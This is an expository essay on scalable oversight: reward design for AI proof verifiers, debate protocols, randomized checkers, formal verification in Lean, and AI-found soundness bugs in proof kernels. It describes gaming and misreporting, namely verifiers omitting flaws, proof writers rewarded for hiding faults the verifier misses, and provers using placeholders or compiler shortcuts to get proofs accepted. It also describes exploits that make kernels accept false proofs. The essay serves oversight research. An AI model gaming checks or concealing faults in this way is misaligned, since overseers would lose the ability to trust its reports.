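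R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier could invent a flaw in a bad proof, give it a score of 0 and receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the flaws in a verifier's analysis exist and justify its score. The new reward was

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a zero in any of them cancels the whole reward.

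The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its ratings were also part of the verifier's reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Even if the whole rise is real, it shows only that the flaws in the report are more likely to be sound, and the verifier could still be leaving others out.

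The meta-verifier's instructions make this explicit. If an analysis finds no errors, the meta-verifier must treat it as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Suppose a proof has two fatal gaps and the experts gave it 0. If the layout is correct, four possible analyses would earn the following rewards:

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports both gaps and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
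| Reports one gap and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports no gaps and gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only an invented gap and gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R_meta penalizes the verifier for the fault it invented but not for the gaps it missed. R_score penalizes it for missing both gaps because the experts knew the proof was bad. Neither term penalizes it for finding one gap and missing the other, since one fatal gap is enough to justify a score of 0.

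The protection against omissions therefore depends on the experts' scores, but Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none, the procedure labelled the proof correct. When every analysis missed a proof's flaws, the proof entered the training data labelled as correct, and R_score then rewarded the verifier for missing those flaws again.

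Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, so this probably didn't happen often. Experts also checked the system's final competition proofs, and the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's analyses. This is good evidence about proofs that experts can still read. On harder proofs, 64 clean analyses by one model would be little evidence against a flaw that the model never detects.

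The same system also shows how a reward can affect whether a model reports its own faults. When the model that wrote the proofs had to review them in the same response, it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Lack of training alone doesn't explain this, because each round's proof writer started as a copy of the verifier. Shao and colleagues responded by basing 76% of the writer's reward on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on the quality of the self-review.

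The reward encourages the writer to admit flaws that the verifier catches. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the writer earns 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for calling the proof correct. But if the proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, and the verifier gives it 1, the writer earns 1 for calling it correct. If the writer instead reports the flaw and gives itself 0, its score disagrees with the verifier's, so it loses the whole reward for the self-review and earns 0.76. The reward therefore discourages the writer from reporting flaws that the verifier misses, which are the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

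The meta-critique in *ScalePRM* addresses omissions more directly. After checking a solution, the model looks for mistakes it missed and steps it wrongly flagged, then revises its verdicts. This gives it a second chance to find a fault, but the same model does both checks, so a blind spot in the first is likely to remain in the second.

### An opponent in place of a list

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more general way to reward the search for faults. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human overseer judges which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose any fault in its opponent's case. The overseer doesn't have to list possible faults, but does have to judge whether the fault on which the debate ends is real.

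*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

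Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a theoretical comparison. A judge who can check a short proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Three studies summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also offer some experimental support. They compared debate with advice from a single model that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with the single adviser. When people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up.

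If the opponent reports no fault, that is evidence that it could not find one that it predicted would win the debate. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer with no stake in the result reporting no fault, but the debater who is wrong still benefits if both debaters tend to miss the same faults.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong, neither may be able to find the fault. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. Efficient tests showed that it wasn't prime, but nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. The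 same thing happens each time the debaters split the range into smaller parts.

The judge can't distrust every long argument in which the opponent fails to locate an error, because a dishonest debater can attack a correct argument by saying that it must have a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, almost any step the judge checks will be correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 100 steps at random has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

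Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and those were much harder to tell apart from honest ones. So an argument may be unsound even if a capable opponent who is trying to win reports no faults in it.

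### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the fault. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim and ends with a question small enough for the human judge to answer directly.

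Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give the main claim a 0% chance, because the main claim needs all ten to be true. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is badly wrong, so it gets little reward. The estimator, rather than the prover, now wins when neither side can locate a fault.

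An honest prover could lose in the same way, so the method needs arguments that still hold when a few parts are doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, because one wrong step is enough to overturn it.

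Their theorem has two parts. For a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be made as small as desired by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that is right about only half the questions therefore earns at most about half of the honest prover's guaranteed payoff. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.)

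The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every question in its own argument and that the argument is stable. If either assumption fails, the method may reject correct work, but the limit on dishonest provers still holds. Both the guarantee and the limit assume that the judge answers the final questions correctly and that everyone accepts the rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion.

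The result is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any particular answer. The proof builds the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has when the method is needed. It shows that a suitable estimator exists and need not be vastly more powerful than the prover, but not that training will find it. The computing power the estimator needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small.

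*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits for the same class of stable arguments. In its version, the prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. The opponent doesn't have to suspect the right subclaim, or even be able to recognise a false one.

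In the example of the drug studies, suppose the prover says that two thirds of them are favourable when most are not. At least a quarter of the studies it calls favourable must be misdescribed, so picking one of them at random finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the argument has three levels like this, one debate leads the judge to a false statement with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Over 300 independent debates, the chance of finding a false statement is about 99%. With 99 studies or subclaims at each level, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 (99³) statements.

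Here the absence of reported faults is evidence of known strength, because if the claim were false, there would be less than a 1% chance of 300 debates all finding no fault. This bound applies to each claim separately and doesn't depend on what the opponent noticed or chose to report. However, the number of debates needed grows quickly for delicate arguments. With ρ = 50 instead of 4, one debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 125,000 chance of finding a false statement. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. The 1% bound also depends on the judge recognising a false statement on reaching one, so a fault that the overseer can't recognise even in its smallest part would pass all 300 debates.

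## Checks that hold whatever the fault, and the specification they depend on

The bound that Li and colleagues proved still depends on a human judge at the end of each debate. Some checks don't need that judge if the overseer can state exactly what counts as correct. These checks compare the work with that specification, so they don't need a fault model either.

### Checking a product without multiplying

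Suppose a capable system multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. It reports that the product is C. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick check for such answers in 1977:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r. Accept if this gives the same result as step 2, and reject otherwise.

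A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. With n = 1,000, one round takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing AB the usual way takes a billion.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 0), steps 2 and 3 both give (19, 43), and the wrong answer passes. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the test rejects it. Of the four possible lists, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

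No wrong answer has a better chance than that. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d somewhere, say in column j. The matching entry of Dr is

d·rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. The error can pass only if this sum is zero. It equals s when rⱼ = 0 and d + s when rⱼ = 1, and these can't both be zero because d isn't. At least one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ therefore exposes the error, so a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

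This argument holds for any kind of error, whether the system mistyped one digit, used a bad algorithm or chose C to deceive. The earlier argument about masking assumed that faults were random, so it could fail if a system searched for faults that pass. Freivalds's test puts the randomness in the check, so such a search doesn't help as long as the system can't predict the coin tosses.

The guarantee disappears if the system can predict the coin tosses. A system that can predict that r will be (1, 0) can put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass. The same problem arises with large matrices if the system can predict all 20 lists. With n = 1,000, each row of D has 1,000 entries but has to satisfy only 20 equations, so many wrong answers pass every round. The overseer must therefore toss the coins after the system has committed to an answer.

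Repeated attempts also weaken the bound. If a model in training submits a million wrong products and the test runs 20 fresh rounds on each, there could be a 61% chance that at least one passes. With 40 rounds, the chance is below one in a million. Computers also often round their results, so the two sides may differ slightly even when C is right. The test then needs a tolerance, and somebody has to decide which errors are too small to matter.

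### Completing the sorting verifier

To enforce the whole specification, the order-only verifier must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. It can keep a tally for each number, adding 1 each time the number occurs in the input and subtracting 1 each time it occurs in the output. The verifier rejects the output if any final tally is not zero. For the input [3, 1, 2], an empty output leaves all three tallies at 1, and the output [3, 3, 3] leaves the tally for 3 at −2.

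With both clauses, the verifier accepts exactly one output for each input, because the smallest number has to come first, the next smallest after it, and so on. It therefore rejects every wrong output, including outputs that no mutation operator would have produced. Its false-acceptance rate stays at zero no matter which system writes the programs, unlike the order-only verifier's.

The verifier checks each output, not the program that produced it. If a program leaves lists beginning with 7, 1, 9 unsorted, testing it on a million other inputs may not reveal the fault, but the verifier will reject the output the first time such a list comes up. This protects the overseer from using a wrong output, though the verifier has to run every time, and a rejection still leaves the overseer without a sorted list.

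### Questions that expose a wrong answer

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checkers judge one answer at a time and may run the program on other inputs as well. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. For any input x and any chosen number k, a checker must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
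- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept the answer or report a fault. Blum and Kannan also required a checker to take much less time than the program, not counting the time spent running the program. This stops the checker from solving the problem again in the same way and repeating the same mistake, as the independently written launch programs did.

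A checker can even confirm a difference that it cannot detect by itself. Suppose a colour-blind overseer holds two balls that look the same, and a system claims that they have different colours. The overseer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the system can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the system can only guess, so it is right half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of answering 20 such questions correctly.

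Blum and Kannan used this idea to check programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. When a program reports that they differ, the checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and has the program compare the result with the first network. If the two networks were the same, nothing in the shuffled copy would show which one the checker had picked.

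This gets around part of the limit that Mahran's lemma describes. The balls look identical to the overseer throughout, but the overseer can perceive the system's answers and test them against the coin. The game shows only that the balls differ, not that the difference is a fault. For names in an unfamiliar language, a system could use the game to prove that it can tell two similar letters apart, but the overseer would still need the alphabet to know which comes first.

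Interactive proofs extend the idea to a conversation with a prover of unlimited computing power. They require that if a claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small, stated probability. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues reached with two competing debaters. However, an honest prover may need enormous computing power, and the claim must be an exact mathematical statement, which excludes claims such as "this report is sound".

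Related techniques now work on language models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds, but producing such proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. The proof would expose a provider that had quietly substituted a cheaper model, but it doesn't show whether the reply is true.

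### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof assistant such as Lean can settle claims about all inputs at once. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, compares the proof assistant's design to a cryptographic certificate. A person or an AI system may search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, but the result has to pass a small program called the kernel, which checks every step. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that a model that hallucinates nonsense does no harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

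This guarantee needs no randomness and holds no matter who or what wrote the proof, provided that the kernel is correct, though kernels have contained errors too. The overseer must also check for proofs that rely on something unproved. Lean allows a placeholder, "sorry", where a proof is missing, and a faster way of doing calculations that depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Freer and Subramanian warn that AI systems use such workarounds to get a proof accepted, even without any aim to deceive. These workarounds are easy to detect, because a single command lists everything a theorem assumes.

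*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, applied that check to 635 proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained the placeholder. Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs relied on the compiler, while all 438 of DeepSeek's relied only on the kernel and the standard assumptions. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the files released as proofs of one benchmark contained only the problems, with placeholders in place of the proofs.

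### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Freer and Subramanian define a type of sorted list to show how Lean can build a requirement into a data type's definition. Each number added to the front must be no larger than those behind it, and the empty list also belongs to the type. The definition requires only order, so an overseer who asked only for output of this type would be checking no more than the order-only verifier does.

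They list several other ways a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. It may define the wrong object or leave out a necessary condition. Library definitions can also obscure awkward cases. For example, Lean's library sets the slope of a curve to 0 wherever the slope doesn't exist, so one of its theorems gives the slope of √x at zero as 0, although the curve is vertical there. The theorem is valid in Lean but would mislead anyone who read "slope" in the ordinary sense.

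In ProofGate, Yang and colleagues inspected proofs and also tried to measure how often formal statements fail to match the problems they are meant to express. They used a language model to score how similar each formal statement was to the same problem in plain language. The model flagged 15.2% of the statements that DeepSeek's prover had proved in one set, even though every proof was valid. A similarity score can misjudge individual statements, but this figure was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that experts had found in another study. The kernel can't lower this rate, because it doesn't take the plain-language problem as input.

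A statement can also be vacuous, like any claim about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. ProofGate includes a probe that looks for counterexamples and tries negated statements, but Yang and colleagues' main findings concern the proofs and the mismatched statements.

Missing requirements are harder to notice than mistaken ones. In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

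decompress(compress(data)) = data.

On its own, this theorem would hold even for a pair of programs that compressed nothing and returned all data unchanged. It also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file. The project had proofs about other parts of compression and decompression, but none about the code that opens ZIP archives.

The blogger had an AI agent attack the program, after removing the theorems and documentation so that knowing about the proofs wouldn't discourage the search. The agent ran about 106 million generated inputs over roughly 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. In the unverified archive code, a 156-byte file with contents declared as several billion gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The code had reserved space for the declared size without comparing it with the size of the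 file.

The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the underlying code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read a vast amount of data into them. This code belongs to the trusted base, the parts of a system that people rely on without a further check, and its correctness was an unproved assumption in the proofs.

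Fuzzing exposed both faults because a crash is easy to recognise, whether or not anyone predicted its cause. It would not have exposed an archive reader that returned the wrong file without crashing.

Knowing the missing rule makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When the model Claude Mythos 5 had only the source code and tried to write informal proofs of correctness, it found eight. When the researchers also supplied the rules, it found all 21. With ordinary code review, supplying the rules raised the number from 11 to 20. Part of the improvement may have come from the model using the broken rules as hints about where to look.

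Models can work out some rules for themselves. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs by code review without being given any rules. It may have remembered some of the older bugs, but it also found five of the nine that no model recognised when asked about them without the code.

### What 123 verified libraries establish

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent project of this kind, in which Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude took rules that software engineers had already written as fuzz tests, turned them into formal specifications, and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, with a typical one around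 600,000. No person had to read them, because a separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed that they met the specifications.

A fuzz test tries one input at a time, while a proof covers all of them. Triggering one bug in an image decoder took about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so it's not surprising that years of testing had missed it. Claude also repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

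The guarantees apply only to test programs built from the libraries for one family of processors, RISC-V, and to inputs up to a set size. The programs run one thread of instructions at a time, include all the code they need and run in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Each proof covers only the properties it names, so a decoder proved never to commit a memory error could still return a blank picture for every file.

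Memory errors are also a kind of fault engineers have known about for decades. With the proofs, the overseer doesn't have to imagine every input that might cause one, but still has to decide which kinds of fault to rule out. The proofs can therefore give a much stronger guarantee against crashes than any number of fuzz tests, but they don't guarantee that the picture is right.

### Whether the gap has only moved

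Once a proof shows that the work meets its specification, the overseer has to judge the specification instead of the work. According to the relocation thesis, this is the same gap in a new place. That is hard to defend for sorting, where the overseer reads two short clauses instead of an unreadable program.

Larger systems show a similar reduction in length. Freer and Subramanian describe Cedar, a language that Amazon's cloud division uses to control who may access what. The working program has 15,700 lines, but its engineers prove their theorems about a 1,700-line model of it. One typical requirement is that a single "deny" overrides any number of "allows", and a person can judge it without reading either version. Through their work on the model, the engineers found four bugs that testing had missed. The proofs don't directly cover the longer program, so the engineers compare it with the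 model on 100 million test cases every night. This comparison has the usual limits of differential testing.

A specification can also remain usable when the work changes. The two clauses for sorting stay the same when a stronger model writes a new program, whereas an estimate from seeded errors may become useless. An author who settles the specification before the work exists cannot adapt it to what the work does. *SWE-PROOF* found that many model-written specifications left out required behaviour, so having a model write one for each new task is risky.

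The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is the best example of a statement fixed in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof that he had found with Claude. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof within a day.

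The short statement relies on a definition of the Riemann zeta function, and that definition could have been wrong. But the people who formalised it had also used a closely related family of functions to prove a known theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if their definitions had been badly mistaken. Freer and Subramanian recommend such sanity checks, along with having someone other than the author read the formal statement.

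Reading the statement can still take rare expertise. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the formal Lean proof has about a million lines. A committee of five physicists reviewed the proof before publishing the code in November. They accepted it about two weeks after the announcement, although they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page explanation.

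Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, spent their time on the theorem's statement. They report that the original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which OpenAI's work passed. The kernel would also have accepted the weaker theorem, and an overseer without their training probably wouldn't have noticed the difference.

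Despite their approval, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem requires this kind of existence proof to establish further properties of the theory as well. His objection is about which theorem would solve the problem, not whether the Lean proof is valid. The gap is smaller than before, because nobody has to check a million lines by hand, but only a few people can judge what remains.

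For some work, a specification hardly reduces the overseer's task. In Maji's study of clinical trials, the programs and their specifications expressed the same eligibility rules, so to judge either one, the overseer has to read the trial documents and decide what each rule means. This interpretation was the hard part, and separate readings often disagreed. A proof that a program meets such a specification rules out coding errors, but it doesn't catch mistakes in interpreting the documents.

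## AI-found soundness bugs in proof checkers

A proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel that accepts it, even when the formal statement it proves means what its author intended. A kernel is also a verifier, and the people who wrote it had their own idea of what could go wrong. In 2026 AI systems, often with help from experts, found a series of soundness bugs in kernels. These bugs let a kernel accept a proof of something that doesn't follow from the rules of its logic.

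The rules of Lean's logic don't depend on the kernel, the program that applies them, so anybody can write another kernel and run it on the same proof. Lean's official kernel is written in C++. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. In slides published in June, Lean (2026) lists several more and argues for comparing their verdicts, as in differential testing. A second check takes little processor time. On Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean kernels, nanoda checks the whole of Mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time, while the official kernel takes 34.

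### What a proof of False is

In Lean, False is a statement that should have no proof. Proving a contradiction such as 0 = 1 gives a proof of False, and a kernel that accepts that proof can be made to accept any statement. If a kernel has accepted proofs of both P and "not P", then "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q. But "not P" rules out P, so Q must hold. Q could be a famous theorem, its negation, or a claim that a program is safe.

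An accepted proof of False shows that the kernel is faulty. An overseer who runs the kernel and sees it accept a proof of 0 = 1 can conclude that something is broken without knowing what.

### The bugs of 2026

Early in the year, with expert guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, and none in Lean's official kernel. Anthropic relied on Rocq to check its 123 libraries.

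This turned out to be weak evidence that the official kernel was sound. On 22 July its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such programs could already cheat in more direct ways, so the bug added little risk. It also didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or systems that might be dishonest. Comparator passes the kernel an exported file, so the author's code never runs in the kernel's process.

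The next bug did affect comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple procedure described in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* The procedure halves a whole number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", which both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted.

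A disproof of an open conjecture is surprising, but someone without other information could have believed it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind it to a small proof of False, which removed any doubt that the checker had a soundness bug. The Lean developers proposed a fix an hour after the report.

The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's bug affected data types that contain collections of themselves, as a folder can contain a list of folders. The kernel rewrites such a type in a simpler form before checking it, and this step could drop parts of the definition that nothing else used, so the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but when an expression took a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify that the expression named the right kind of record.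 The "disproof" put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a part of the definition that Lean never checked.

Jeremy Chen reported the Nanoda bug, and Nanoda's developers fixed it about a week before anyone reported Lean's. The disproof passed only the older version of Nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

People found more bugs as they examined the kernel more closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and another fixed a possible one. The rest were mostly extra precautions. Two of the five bugs could have misled people who used comparator without an external kernel such as nanoda.

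Eleven days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) described a bug that let both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept a proof of False. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical. Suppose one proof that "a suitable number exists" uses 0 and another uses 1. If a program could extract the number from each proof, 0 would have to equal 1. The kernel therefore restricts what can be extracted from a proof. But for certain malformed expressions, it did not detect that it was handling a proof, so it did not apply the restriction. The developers believed that lean4lean, another external kernel, did not have the bug.

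OpenAI's internal models produced an exploit for this bug and found another. Lean's kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal. Although equality is transitive, the kernel's comparison method sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so it might reject A = C when checking it directly but accept it after the other two comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two proofs of False, both of which nanoda rejected.

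*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in Lean outside the kernel. The company's staff found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. When a program requested the piece of a text starting at an enormously distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty piece, but its compiled code gave the whole text. Combining the two results let the staff "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and therefore anything else, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

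The table compares six of these faults.

| Where the fault was | What went wrong | What would expose a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel (the Collatz case) | It skipped unused parts of some data types | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| Lean's kernel and nanoda | Both accepted a forbidden use of a proof | Probably lean4lean |
| Lean's kernel | Judgements of equality depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
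| Lean's runtime | A counter used in managing memory could overflow | nanoda |
| GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers | Old versions gave wrong results in rare cases | Any kernel that doesn't use GMP |
| Lean's compiled code for handling text | It disagreed with the logical definition | The list of what the theorem assumes |

The last fault was easy to expose because the false proof used the compiler shortcut, which Lean lists among a theorem's assumptions.

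### Why one witness exposes so many faults

These faults have little in common. Someone writing tests for a kernel might well think of a skipped check, but is less likely to think of an overflowing memory counter or the order of earlier comparisons. The searchers didn't need a complete list of possible faults, because they could try anything that might lead to a proof of False, and the kernel's response showed whether they had succeeded. This suits AI systems particularly well, because they can make many attempts without waiting for a person to judge each one.

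A proof of False also helps overseers recognise faults they would otherwise miss. Few overseers could read the kernel's code for simplifying data types and notice that a check was missing, but anyone can see that something is wrong if the kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. The overseer in the alphabet example had no such way to turn a violation of an unfamiliar rule into an obvious mistake.

This works because people can combine a statement that a kernel wrongly accepts, even one about an obscure data type, with other theorems until they reach a contradiction. In most verifiers, an error on one input implies nothing about other inputs. For example, if a sorting verifier wrongly accepts an unsorted list beginning with 7, 1, 9, we can't infer whether it would also accept an empty list.

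Accepting an invalid proof doesn't always lead straight to a contradiction. If a kernel had a fault that let through only a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, deriving False would also require a valid proof of the conjecture. And if a theorem is true, a reader who sees only the theorem won't notice that its proof is invalid. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the evidence of the fault in the Trail of Bits example was the equality between an empty and a non-empty text, rather than the theorem itself.

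A proof of False also can't show that a formal statement has the wrong meaning, or that a kernel rejects valid proofs. It shows that the kernel is faulty, but not which earlier proofs, if any, depended on the fault. People can recheck those proofs with a repaired kernel, as Brossard (2026) recommends for security-critical work in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

### Which other verifiers have such a witness

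Many verification tools use an automated solver to check whether a set of equations or conditions has a solution, and treat a result of "no solution" as proof that some failure is impossible. If that result is wrong, any actual solution proves the error. For example, if the solver reports that no whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, the number 3 refutes it, because its square, 9, leaves a remainder of 2. An overseer can check such a solution without knowing how the solver works, though finding one may be hard.

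Solvers do contain soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that the company found in cvc5, a widely used solver, while testing its own verification tool. The bug was in the part of cvc5 that handles finite field arithmetic, a kind of remainder arithmetic.

Crashes are a similar witness for programs, as the fuzzing of lean-zip showed, but wrong answers needn't ever lead to one.

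Answer checkers and language-model judges sometimes contradict themselves. If a judge prefers essay A to B, B to C and C to A on a single scale of quality, at least one of its preferences is wrong. Looking for such contradictions is a weaker check than looking for a proof of False, because many faults never produce a contradiction. A judge that always prefers the longer essay is consistent, so an overseer who doesn't know which essay is better can't show that the judge is wrong. Unit tests have a similar limitation. A blank or obviously useless submission that passes them is convincing evidence of a fault, but a subtle gap in the tests doesn't usually allow anyone to construct such a submission.

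The method that worked well on proof-checker kernels won't transfer to most of the verifiers an overseer uses, because it needs a verdict that everyone knows is wrong and a way to get from an unfamiliar fault to that verdict.

### The case for many kernels under attack

Brossard quotes a comment that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, made on the Collatz bug report: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. The organisation that develops Lean responded by promising more testing, more precautions inside the kernel and more independent implementations, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

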